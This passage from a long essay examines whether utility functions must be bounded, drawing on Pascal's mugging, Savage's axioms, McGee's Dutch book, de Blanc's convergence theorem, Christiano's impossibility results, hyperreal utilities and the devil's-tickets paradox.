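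### Choosing and judging

Whether this matters depends on what we want a utility function to describe. If it summarises a person's dispositions to choose, then two functions that fit all of these dispositions equally well are equally correct. The linear rule "n lives are worth n" and a smooth function whose K is a googolplex disagree only about gambles in which the numbers of lives are on the scale of a googolplex. If nothing a person could do would fit one function better than the other, then on this view there is no fact about which is her real utility function.

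On this reading, the argument shows that a person's behaviour could never establish that she values anything at a googolplex, but it does not show that she has a bound. A defender of bounded utility might prefer the bounded function because it posits nothing beyond the evidence, while an opponent might prefer the linear one because it is shorter. Only a bound much lower than a googolplex would stop the mugger. A bound that low corresponds to dispositions she might have, so we have to examine those dispositions to find out whether she has one.

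On another reading, utility expresses a judgement about what matters. People regularly make such judgements about quantities they can't feel. If we told a shopper in the bird experiment that people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, she would probably think that the answers failed to reflect the difference, rather than that the extra 198,000 birds were worth only $8. She could judge that 200,000 birds matter a hundred times as much as 2,000 without feeling a hundred times as much concern, and she could extend the same judgement to a googolplex of birds.

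The finite-brain argument does little to undermine a judgement like this. But the judgement doesn't determine which risks she should take, so she also has to decide how to treat gambles before she has a utility function.

One contributor to a separate online discussion of the mugging tried to keep an unbounded measure of moral importance but limit its influence on decisions. He imagined that 3↑↑↑↑3 people were being tortured and that he could save 1,000 of them by getting off a comfortable couch. If the measure of the tragedy were bounded, saving 1,000 people would barely change it. So he proposed to measure the tragedy without a bound and apply the bound only to the difference between the two options, which is 1,000 people.

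The problem arises when there are more than two options. Suppose he would pay up to 1 − e^(−n/1,000) units for an option that saves n more lives than the alternative. He would pay up to 0.63 units to save the first 1,000 people and another 0.63 to save the next 1,000, but only 0.86 to save all 2,000 at once. Someone could therefore charge him almost 1.26 units for the two rescues, then pay him a little more than 0.86 to give up both. He would be left with neither rescue and about 0.4 units poorer. As another commenter told him, his method doesn't produce a well-defined utility function, and he accepted this.

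### What does refusing the mugger show?

Critics of bounded utility also warn against treating our inability to imagine enormous value as evidence that it is impossible. When komponisto and jsteinhardt debated whether any outcome could be worth 10^750 units, komponisto complained that the case against it amounted to "I can't imagine anything with such high utility!" He said he had no idea what his values would look like if a superintelligence worked out their implications for whole galaxies. He wanted a better reason to rule out such an outcome, though he didn't claim to know that one exists.

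Our imaginations can also get the order of large values wrong. Yudkowsky observes that most people find eternal life in heaven less intimidating than 3↑↑↑↑3 years on a cloud, although eternity is longer. In his view, "infinity" seems reassuring because it has no features to picture. If a finite period can seem longer than an infinite one, the fact that a googolplex happy lives don't seem much better than a trillion is only weak evidence that they aren't.

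Defenders of bounded utility have a good reply to this. People reject the mugger's offer as soon as they hear it. They don't first estimate that the probability he is honest is below one in 3↑↑↑↑3, since human intuition can't handle such probabilities. Another commenter in the discussion that included the couch argued that if you had an argument that the probability falls faster than the promise grows, and then found a mistake in it, you probably still wouldn't pay. The commenter concluded that your real reason for refusing is that you don't want tiny probabilities to control your decisions, which is how an agent with a bounded utility function would reason.

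However, an immediate refusal may only mean that you haven't paid attention to the number. Suppose the stranger offers to save one person instead of 3↑↑↑↑3. If you think five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life and that there's a one-in-a-million chance he is honest, you should refuse even if your utility function is unbounded. If you also refuse the larger offer without considering how much larger it is, you are like the shoppers who offered $25 for any number of birds. A bounded utility function would lead to the same refusal, so you can't tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right.

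People also tend to intuitively dismiss small chances when the stakes are quite ordinary. In the comments on *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, Scott Alexander said that even a one-in-a-million risk that a particle accelerator would destroy the world was equivalent to killing 6,000 people. David Gerard thought the true risk was far smaller, but he also found the comparison itself absurd, and imagined an engineer switching on the machine and asking how many people it had just killed.

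Alexander answered with an inverse lottery of ten million tickets. Anyone who takes a ticket receives a dollar, but the holder of the drawn ticket must pay $15 million. Each ticket has an expected cost of $1.50, so taking one loses 50 cents on average. Yet almost everyone who takes one could point out that they gained a dollar and nothing bad happened. Someone who trusted the intuition that a very small chance amounts to nothing would take as many tickets as possible.

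The commenter's test is better evidence than people's first reactions because it is based on what they would do once they understood the numbers. Most people would probably turn down the inverse lottery once they worked through the arithmetic. Shoppers who saw all three bird questions together might also change their answers. But many people, including Yudkowsky, follow every step of the mugger's calculation and still refuse to pay, so their refusal is less likely to be a simple mistake about size.

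It still doesn't show that their utilities are bounded. Someone who keeps her five dollars and says she won't act on tiny probabilities may mean that no prize could be good enough to justify such a long shot. Or she may think that some prizes would be good enough if only their goodness counted, but that a sensible person disregards chances that small.

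## Does the mathematics of expected utility require a bound?

Refusing the mugger doesn't settle whether a person's utilities are bounded, so some mathematicians and philosophers have tried to show, without relying on anyone's reactions, that unbounded utility functions conflict with the axioms of rational choice.

An unbounded utility function is compatible with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as long as every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. For example, an agent whose utility equals the number of paper clips can calculate the expected utility of any such gamble and satisfy all four conditions. Problems arise with gambles that have infinitely many possible prizes, such as the St Petersburg game.

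### What the axioms say about infinite gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that an agent values a gamble with finitely many outcomes at its expected utility. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a St Petersburg game pays 2^n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. Its expected utility is infinite, but the theorem's axioms give every gamble a finite value, so the agent must value the game at something other than its expected utility.

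Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow some very strange valuations. Suppose she values the game at 10 units. The axioms still require her to value a gamble with finitely many parts at the average of those parts. The first toss has a one in two chance of landing heads and giving her 2 units, so she must value the game that remains after one tail at 18 units, because half of 2 plus half of 18 is 10. By the same reasoning, she must value the game that remains after n tails at 2^n × (10 − n). After ten tails, this is zero, although the smallest prize she can still win is 2,048 units. After eleven tails, it is negative, so she would accept a loss to get out of a game that is certain to give her at least 4,096 units.

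Excluding such preferences requires a further axiom. Leonard Savage included one in 1954, in a system that derives an agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. Under this axiom, called P7, an agent who considers gamble F at least as good as every outcome that gamble G could yield must consider F at least as good as G. Likewise, if she considers every outcome of G at least as good as F, she must consider G at least as good as F. An agent who follows P7 can't value a game at zero when its worst prize is 2,048 units.

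But P7 also excludes unbounded utility functions. To see why, let F be the St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility, and let G be the same game except that it gives 4 units instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads.

1. G is better than F. It pays more if the first toss lands heads and the same otherwise.
2. F is better than any single outcome. If the game stopped after N tosses, it would be worth N units, and F is at least as good as this for every N.
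3. So F is better than every outcome that G could yield. By P7, F is at least as good as G, which contradicts step 1.

If the agent's utility function is bounded, step 2 fails because no gamble can be better than all of its own possible outcomes.

Savage hadn't foreseen this. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, reports that Fishburn and Savage discovered it later, and that Arrow found the same result for a similar set of axioms. Most writers blamed Savage's axioms P6 and P7. Wakker instead blames completeness, because Savage's version requires the agent to rank every gamble anyone could define, including those with infinite expected utility. He knows of no sensible way to rank them all.

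Wakker therefore requires the agent to rank only gambles with finite expected utility, and he proves that Savage's other axioms are then compatible with an unbounded utility function. The theory can then cover gambles whose payoffs follow a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value. He adds a condition called truncation-continuity, which requires, roughly, that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when its most extreme prizes are capped at a high enough level. The St Petersburg game doesn't contradict Wakker's axioms, because they don't require the agent to rank it.

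Savage's axioms therefore require a bound only for an agent who can rank every gamble. They don't determine how high the bound is. Limits of a million and a googolplex both satisfy P7, but an agent with the higher limit would still give her wallet to Bostrom's mugger.

### A series of good bets that loses for certain

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with an unbounded utility function is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she finds attractive one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The argument requires only that larger and larger prizes exist. *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky's reply to McGee, points out that it doesn't assume that utility is linear in anything or that any outcome has infinite utility.

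The bets depend on when a fair coin first lands heads. In the version that *Trust in Bayes* discusses, the agent loses 1 unit of utility or gains 3 on the first bet, and loses 10 or gains 21 on the third. The table shows how the first four bets can fit together.

| First heads | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
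| Toss 2 | 1/4 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |
| Expected value | | +1/4 | +1/8 | +1/16 | +1/32 | |

Every bet is favourable. Bet 1, for example, has an expected value of half of −1 plus a quarter of 3, which is 1/4. The expected values of all the bets add up to 1/2. But if she accepts every bet, she loses 1 unit overall no matter which toss first lands heads, because any win is outweighed by a slightly larger loss on the next bet. The only exception is if the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero.

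She would do well if she accepted only some of the bets. If she accepts the first three, she loses 1 unit if the coin first lands heads on any of the first three tosses, but wins 21 if it first lands heads on the fourth. The expected value is 7/16. Each extra bet roughly doubles this jackpot and halves its chance, so however many bets she accepts, the jackpot contributes almost 1.5 units to their expected value. If she accepts all of them, there is no last bet and so no jackpot, and she just loses 1 unit.

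A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …, which has no definite total. Grouping the terms as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + … gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit, but grouping them as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + … gives −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which falls without limit.

The table has the same flaw. Adding up the columns gives 1/2, but adding up the rows gives −1. The two methods would have to agree if the amounts at stake, multiplied by their probabilities and added without regard to sign, had a finite total. That total is infinite because bet 1 contributes 1.25, bet 2 contributes 2.125, and later bets contribute almost 3 each.

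A bound on the agent's total utility prevents the Dutch book. Suppose she can gain at most 1,000 units. The bookmaker can provide the eighth bet's prize, which is worth 765, but the ninth bet would need a prize worth 1,533, and nothing is worth that much to her. If she accepts the first eight bets, she has a 255 in 256 chance of losing 1 unit and a 1 in 512 chance of winning 765, so accepting them raises her expected utility. More generally, if her utility is bounded and each bet raises her expected utility given the bets she has already accepted, the whole series can't lower it.

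The commenter isn't convinced that this is a reason to adopt a bound. We accept that some infinite sums, such as −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, have no total, and we don't conclude from this that there must be a largest whole number.

McGee concedes that nobody ever faces infinitely many bets, but he would find it surprising if people could be rational only because their choices are finite in number. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky answers that infinite plans cause trouble for agents with bounded utility too. Suppose nothing could ever be worth more than a dollar to you. Someone offers to exchange your 50 cents for 75 cents tomorrow, then your 75 cents for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. Each exchange is an improvement, but if you accept them all, you never spend anything.

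This shows that a bound doesn't make every infinite plan safe. The trader in Yudkowsky's example goes wrong because he waits forever, but an unbounded agent can also lose without doing so. McGee's agent can agree to all the bets in advance and know that she will have lost 1 unit as soon as the coin lands heads, which usually takes only a toss or two.

Her best defence is to stop early. If she stops after ten bets, she gets almost all of the available half unit. Stopping after eleven or twelve would be slightly better, so no stopping point is best, but many are good. A real agent would also have strong reason to doubt that the bookmaker could pay, since by the hundredth bet he must be able to cover about 4 × 10^30 units.

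### Making large worlds improbable

Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends unbounded utility more generally, using an example in which each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit and the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2^n. The utility function is unbounded, but the expected number of planets is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

An agent with these beliefs wouldn't accept McGee's bets for long. The third bet offers a 1 in 16 chance of winning 21 units. But she thinks the chance that the universe contains at least 21 planets is only 1/2^20, or about one in a million. She would conclude that the bookmaker almost certainly can't pay.

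Several commenters on Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) take the same view. One of them argues that most or all of the problems people attribute to unbounded utilities arise only when the agent's probabilities don't shrink fast enough to give her a finite expected utility. Evidence can't easily make a finite expected utility infinite. When utilities are never negative, learning something that had a probability of one in a million can multiply her expected utility by at most a million. If the agent in the example expected 2 planets beforehand, she can expect no more than 2 million afterwards.

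But she must be very confident about how fast the probabilities fall. Suppose she considers a series of theories about the universe. Theory 1 predicts 2 planets on average, theory 2 predicts 4, theory 3 predicts 8, and so on. She gives theory 1 a probability of 1/2, theory 2 1/4, theory 3 1/8, and so on. Every theory predicts a finite number of planets, but each one adds 1 to the overall expected number, which is therefore infinite. To keep it finite, she has to give the later theories even lower probabilities, and it isn't obvious what evidence could justify this.

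Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that the planet example relies on a very strange set of beliefs, in which large things are improbable simply because they are large.

### de Blanc's theorem

In 2009, Peter de Blanc proved that no unbounded utility function of a certain broad kind has a finite expectation if the agent takes every computable possibility seriously. His paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2018 version), concerns an idealised agent that exchanges actions and perceptions with an unknown environment, one step at a time. The environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions, and the agent tries to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

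The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. There is also a computable way to get from any such program to a positive number that the environment's probability is at least as high as. Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, is the standard example.
- The agent's utility function is *computably unbounded*. This means that a program can look at the first part of a sequence of perceptions and sometimes certify that the whole sequence has at least a certain utility, however it continues. There is no limit to the utilities that the program can certify.

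Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is computably unbounded below as well as above, the expected utility is always undefined. The proof shows that some utilities grow faster than any computable set of probabilities can shrink.

1. Choose any number m. A program can search through possible perceptions until it finds a sequence with a certified utility of at least m.
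2. Any program that prints a number can therefore become an environment. The environment runs the program, finds perceptions worth at least the number it prints, and shows them to the agent whatever the agent does.
3. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. No computable function keeps up with B(n). If some function f did, we could write a program that looked up its own position in the list, m, and printed a number larger than f(m) allows B(m) to be. But B(m) is at least as large as anything the program at position m prints, so this is a contradiction.
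4. By the first assumption, a program can calculate a ceiling on one divided by the probability of each of these environments. Since B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many environments have a utility larger than one divided by their probability.
5. Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them. The sum therefore can't settle on a finite total.

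Learning more doesn't help, because De Blanc constructs the environments so that they first reproduce everything the agent has already seen. The agent's observations can therefore only make these environments more probable. The environments also ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute to the expected utility of every policy, and the agent can't choose between policies by comparing their expected utilities.

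The theorem doesn't apply to the planet example because the example violates its first assumption. A short program can describe a universe with 3↑↑↑↑3 planets, and Solomonoff induction would give that universe a probability vastly higher than 1/2^n with n = 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that keeps its expected number of planets finite can still give every computable universe some probability. But by de Blanc's theorem, no program could then calculate how low those probabilities might go.

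De Blanc also suggests other ways to avoid the problem. The agent's utility could depend on something besides its perceptions. He thinks the assumption that it depends only on perceptions may be the most questionable in the paper, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families but not about the families themselves. The utility function could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. This resembles komponisto's proposal that value should grow only with complexity. Finally, the agent could ignore some computable environments. De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution, because it guarantees a finite answer.

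No real agent could carry out this calculation, since it would involve infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them ever finish. A real agent might approximate it with a finite sum by considering only programs up to a certain length and running them for a limited time. But a slightly longer program might produce an environment whose contribution outweighed everything else. The agent's choices would then depend on where it stopped, and more computing power would not guarantee that it came closer to the right answer. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants such an agent to have an unbounded utility function, though it is equally a reason to doubt that the agent should use these probabilities.

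### A gamble that is better than itself

Unlike de Blanc's theorem, Christiano's results in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* don't depend on a particular approach to probability. They also assume only that the agent has preferences between gambles, not that she has a utility function.

Christiano uses "unbounded" to mean that there is a series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. Suppose the prizes are worth 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A gamble gives the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. After you draw a prize but before you receive it, someone offers to replace it with a coin toss, in which you get the next prize up on heads and nothing on tails.

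The exchange is worth accepting no matter what you have drawn. If you drew nothing, it gives you an even chance of 1 unit. If you drew 1, it gives you an even chance of 3, which is worth 1.5 units, and if you drew 3, it gives you an even chance of 7, which is worth 3.5. Under Christiano's dominance rule, a gamble improves if every part of it improves, so the gamble with the exchange is better than the gamble without it.

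But the exchange hasn't changed the gamble. You had a 1/2 chance of drawing nothing, and half the time this becomes a prize of 1, so your chance of getting 1 is still 1/4. Your chance of getting 3 is still half of that, or 1/8, and the chances of all the other prizes are also unchanged. The gamble is therefore better than itself. To avoid this conclusion, an agent has to reject the dominance rule, refuse to consider such gambles or stop valuing each prize twice as much as the last.

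The same problem makes her vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off by her own standards. Suppose she has a ticket for a St Petersburg game whose prizes are units of utility. The game is over, but she hasn't seen the result. Someone offers to reveal it for free and then let her exchange her prize plus 2 units for a new ticket.

If she learns that she has won 64 units, she will pay for the exchange, because the new ticket has infinite expected utility. She would do the same whatever prize she had won. So if she learns the result, she is certain to end up with a new ticket and 2 units less, which is worse than her present ticket. She would rather pay 1 unit not to find out. But this leaves her 1 unit worse off than if she had looked at the result and kept her prize.

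An agent who values a St Petersburg ticket more than any prize it could yield has a reason to avoid free information about which prize she will get. She would have no such reason if her utility function were fixed and her expected utilities were finite.

The money pump works only if the trader can pay any prize, however large. If the most he can pay is 2^40 units, about a trillion, a new ticket is worth 40 units to her, so she will exchange a prize of 32 or less but keep one of 64 or more. She then benefits from seeing the result, and the money pump fails. As with McGee's bets, only someone with unlimited resources can exploit her, and only if she is certain enough that he has them.

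### When prizes and losses are both unlimited

An agent might respond to these arguments by treating all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good, or as impossible to compare. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because someone whose expected utility was already infinite would see no benefit in an extra dollar in every possible world, or in doubling the probability of every good one.

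This response also fails to deal with gambles in which both the prizes and the losses grow without limit. Suppose a gamble pays +1 with a probability of 1/2, −3 with 1/4, +7 with 1/8, −15 with 1/16 and so on. We can divide the possible results into pairs:

- If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad. Someone who knew only that the result was +1 or −3 would think +1 twice as likely and expect to lose 1/3 of a unit. She would expect to lose the same amount in every other pair.
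- If we leave the first result by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is good. The first result is +1, and each pair has an expected value of +1/3.

Under Christiano's weaker dominance rule, a gamble made up entirely of parts that are better than nothing is itself better than nothing, and a gamble made up entirely of parts that are worse than nothing is itself worse. This gamble would have to be both better and worse than nothing. He thinks an agent who gives up even this rule may still talk about probabilities but isn't really using them to make decisions.

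Another version of the argument uses results that exactly cancel, such as +1, −2, +4 and −8 with the same probabilities. If we pair them from the beginning, every pair is worth nothing, so the whole gamble should be worth nothing. But if we set aside the +1 and pair the rest, those pairs are also worth nothing, so the gamble should be worth the same as a one in two chance of 1 unit. Christiano's rule here is that if every part of a gamble is exactly as good as some outcome, the whole gamble is too. He finds it even stranger to reject this rule than to reject the weaker dominance rule.

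He considers a bounded utility function by far the easiest solution, but points out that people whose preferences are unbounded may not be free to choose it. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and look for a different theory.

Many commenters would prefer to give up something smaller. All of Christiano's proofs combine infinitely many gambles into one, and one critic isn't convinced that an agent must have preferences about every such combination. Christiano agrees that his argument assumes this, but he thinks an agent's actual beliefs probably already contain such a combination. When he considers how many happy people there could be in the worlds he thinks possible, his own expectation seems to him to diverge, as the expected payoff of the St Petersburg game does.

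Others propose that an agent should consider only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects that a person might face infinitely many different decisions during their life, each with finitely many outcomes. Their parents' decision about how to raise them affects all these later decisions, so it has infinitely many possible outcomes.

One commenter replies that physics may limit the number of outcomes. If a region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and the part of the universe we can affect is finite, there are only finitely many ways our future could go. Christiano's proofs then don't apply, but an agent who cares only about those futures still has a bounded utility function, because one of the futures must be the best.

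The dominance rules look compelling because they hold whenever every expected utility is finite. Someone with an unbounded utility function can say that the rules fail for gambles that are better than every one of their possible outcomes, and that we have no experience of such gambles. I think this answer is coherent. But it requires her either to keep these gambles out of her beliefs or to find another way to compare them.

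### Infinite values of different sizes

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) argues that decision theorists have been too quick to solve a technical problem about infinity by adopting bounded utility functions, which change an agent's choices even when all the possibilities are finite. The standard theory has only one positive infinite value, so it treats a St Petersburg ticket, two such tickets and a one in two chance of a ticket as equally good. Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes.

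Ord's method represents an infinite sum by its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the infinite number they represent ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the totals 2, 4, 6 and so on, so it equals 2ω. The St Petersburg game, with prizes in units of utility, has an expected value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω. If we double all the prizes, the game is worth 2ω. A one in two chance of playing is worth ω/2, and the game plus an extra unit of utility is worth ω + 1. Because these values differ, the agent can again prefer more to less.

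Sums whose running totals swing back and forth are harder to evaluate. The running totals of −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … are −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, …. To decide which hyperreal number they represent, we have to choose whether the odd or the even positions count. The sum is ω/2 if the even positions count and −ω/2 − 1/2 if the odd ones do. Ord prefers to leave this choice open and accept only what is true either way. We then can't say whether the sum is positive or negative, but we can say that adding 7 to one of its terms makes it larger by exactly 7.

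The value of an infinite sum can also depend on the order of its terms. The sum 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + … is worth about half as much as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, although both contain infinitely many ones. This may not matter for repeated coin tosses, which have a natural order. But de Blanc's agent adds up the contributions of all computable environments, which have no natural order. Two agents with the same beliefs could list the environments differently and reach different totals.

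Christiano comments that extending the real numbers doesn't avoid any of his contradictions. His proofs concern preferences between gambles, so they apply whatever kind of number represents those preferences. In the gamble with the free exchange, each exchange raises the expected value by half a unit, so on Ord's method the whole gamble should be half a unit better with the exchange. But the prizes and their probabilities are the same with or without it, so calculating the gamble's value directly from them gives no improvement. An agent who uses hyperreal values must still decide which calculation to trust, and she must give up a dominance rule if she relies on the second. One commenter who favours hyperreal utilities agrees that they don't solve the problems with St Petersburg gambles, but thinks they are well suited to comparing worlds with infinite amounts of value.

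An agent who accepts infinite values also has to give up continuity, the axiom that excluded Pascal's infinitely good heaven. If a St Petersburg ticket is worth ω, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is still more than any finite number. A mugger would no longer need to fit the size of his promise to Pascal's probability that he is honest. He could promise everyone the same ticket, and anyone who gave him a positive real probability of being honest, however small, would have to hand over everything they had.

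## Do our preferences about very large populations support a bound or tell against it?

The mugger offers an enormous prize with a minute probability, so when people refuse him, it is hard to tell which they object to. We can remove the minute probability by considering choices between very large populations at ordinary odds. Our preferences in some of these cases support a bound on utility, but in others a bounded agent looks absurdly cautious.

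### A certain civilisation or a one in ten chance

In an online discussion of the mugging, one critic of linear utility in lives describes a choice. Humanity can grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people who all live long and happy lives, or it can take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The critic expects almost everyone to choose the certain civilisation. But an agent with linear utility in lives takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected population is 10^101, ten times as large.

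The usual reasons for refusing the mugger don't help the linear agent here. The case involves no incredible claim, people deal with chances of 10 per cent every day, and the larger civilisation is only a hundred times the size of the smaller one.

The critic's second example concerns a single life. You can live normally for n more years, or live next year normally and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it each time. Most people would choose the normal life, even if they expected next year to be better than their average year. But if the utility of a life were the sum of the utilities of its years, anyone who expected that should choose the repetition. This suggests that people care about how their experiences fit together, so a copy of something good may add less than the original. It doesn't suggest a limit, because someone who rejects the repetition could still think that new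 and different years would go on adding value for ever.

Another participant objected that these are first reactions, which we already know are insensitive to scope. He admitted that he would probably give the same amount to charity if the best charities were ten times as effective, but he didn't conclude that the extra lives were worthless to him. He thought the purpose of considering such cases was to decide when to overrule our intuitions.

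The critic answered that we need a reason to overrule these preferences, and that the reason we have for ordinary numbers doesn't extend to astronomical ones. Rescues of 1,000 and 10,000 people are both tiny compared with the world's population. If the second weren't worth about ten times as much as the first, the curve relating value to the number of lives would have to bend sharply within a few thousand lives of the present total, and nobody thinks it does. But any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The argument therefore supports treating utility as linear for ordinary rescues, but gives no reason to treat it as linear all the way to 10^102.

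In the choice between civilisations, the gamble will probably kill everyone now alive. Someone might refuse it for the sake of those people, or because it would end every human project. A cleaner version would leave humanity at its present size if the gamble failed. This change makes no practical difference to the linear agent, because eight billion is negligible compared with 10^100. Many people would probably still choose the certain civilisation, and their reluctance to gamble would then be better evidence of how they value numbers of people.

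### Why this does not establish a bound

A person can reject linear utility and still have an unbounded utility function. Suppose her utility is the cube root of the number of happy people. The certain civilisation is worth about 2.2 × 10^33, and the gamble is worth a tenth of 10^34, or 10^33. She therefore refuses the gamble. With a square root, she would be indifferent. With a logarithm, she would value the certain civilisation almost ten times as much as the gamble.

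All three functions are unbounded, so the mugger can still exploit an agent who has any of them. For example, an agent might have saved no lives so far, give his promise a probability of 10^-18, and value five dollars as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life. If her utility is the cube root of lives saved, he has to promise a little over 10^45 lives to get the five dollars. If it is the logarithm, he needs a number with about 300 trillion digits, and 3↑↑↑3 is far larger.

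As with jsteinhardt's five-dollar question, preferences reveal a bound only if we fix the probability. If you would turn down a 10 per cent chance of *any* finite civilisation to keep a certain one of 10^100 happy people, then no outcome is more than ten times as good as that one, measured from extinction. But if you also think 10^100 people are 10^90 times as good as 10^10, this limit is too high to stop the mugger.

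The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a similar argument that starts from a long and happy life, which is much more familiar than a civilisation of 10^100. Lehmann summarises it in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If your utility function is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize is so good that you would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing meant something much worse, such as an early death. At a probability of one in a billion, you would be accepting almost certain death, which Aumann finds very unreasonable. Anyone who would refuse that gamble whatever the prize must think that no outcome is more than a billion times as good as a long and happy life, on a scale where an early death counts as zero.

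Lehmann replies that Aumann's argument counts against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. A long and happy life might have infinite utility and be the best possible outcome, in which case no prize would tempt you to give it up. A patient with only weeks to live would choose an operation that had any chance at all of giving her such a life, and Lehmann doesn't think we could call her irrational. But someone with these preferences could never cross a road to buy a newspaper if crossing lowered her chance of a long life at all.

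Aumann's argument is persuasive about what people want for themselves, but less so about what they want for others. Suppose a woman could give up her life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people from certain death. On average this would save 8,000 lives. Many people would admire her for it, and few would think it as unreasonable as trading her life for a chance of private bliss. Her utility could therefore be bounded in how good her own future is but unbounded in the number of people she helps.

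### Do imagined utopias level off?

In *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, Alice Blair relies on introspection, trying to imagine an ideal world and then improve it. Whether she adds more happy people, makes one person extremely happy or increases anything else she values, each further change seems to bring the world closer to an optimum by less than the last. If her utility were the number of paper clips, she could always make the world substantially better by adding more. She allows that some people's values may work like that. When a commenter asked where her bound was, she placed it above her hopes for how well humanity's future could go, but not wildly above them.

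It is hard to tell a bounded utility function from a slowly growing one by imagining additions to a population. If utility is the logarithm of population, the second ten billion people add much less than the first, and the third ten billion add less again. Someone imagining these additions would feel that the value of her utopia was levelling off, even though its utility had no upper limit.

A second difficulty is that people get used to good things, as the newly rich seem to. One commenter wonders whether this "hedonic treadmill" explains the feeling that a world can't get much better. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, similarly suggests that a future society just within reach may seem almost perfect until we get used to it and notice how much better things could be. If this happened repeatedly, we would keep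 finding that the best possible future was still far off.

Another commenter thinks that an agent with a bounded utility function would care less and less about each new thing as it approached the highest possible utility, until it reached a "utility death" in which nothing interested it. But utility describes the risks an agent would take. Near the bound, the agent would become less willing to take risks for further improvement. It could still enjoy every new thing as much as ever while refusing to gamble its whole future for one more.

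### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) base an objection on this fading willingness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, God gives you a ticket on your deathbed good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent and otherwise nothing. You accept. He then offers 100 years at 99.8 per cent, and keeps making offers that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

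| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 10^20,000 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

Each exchange looks worth accepting, since it gives you ten times as much life for a slightly higher risk of dying that night. But if you accept all 50,000, you give up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

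The numbers in the story don't matter. Suppose that for any prize, some larger prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A series of slight drops can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then some ticket with a minute chance of success is better than the certain prize we started with. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of these properties:

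- It is fanatical (they say "reckless"). However good a certain prize is, any tiny chance of a large enough prize is better.
- It is timid. At some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
- It is intransitive. Each ticket can be better than the one before, although the last is worse than the first.

An intransitive agent could repeatedly pay a little for each better ticket and then pay again to exchange the last for the first. Beckstead and Thomas leave intransitive preferences to other writers and concentrate on fanaticism and timidity. In expected utility theory, an agent is fanatical about a good if her utility from it has no upper limit and timid if it has one. An agent with an unbounded utility function is therefore fanatical even if the function grows slowly. With logarithmic utility, you would stop after about a thousand of the exchanges in the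 table, but if the devil doubled the number of digits in the prize each time, you would accept every offer.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post written in response, rejects the demand for a theory that covers such cases. It argues that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that we can sometimes violate it without being irrational. This is a reasonable attitude to a paradox that nobody will face, but someone who did face the devil would still have to stop at one of his tickets or go on to the end, and could ask which option was better.

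### Where a bounded agent stops

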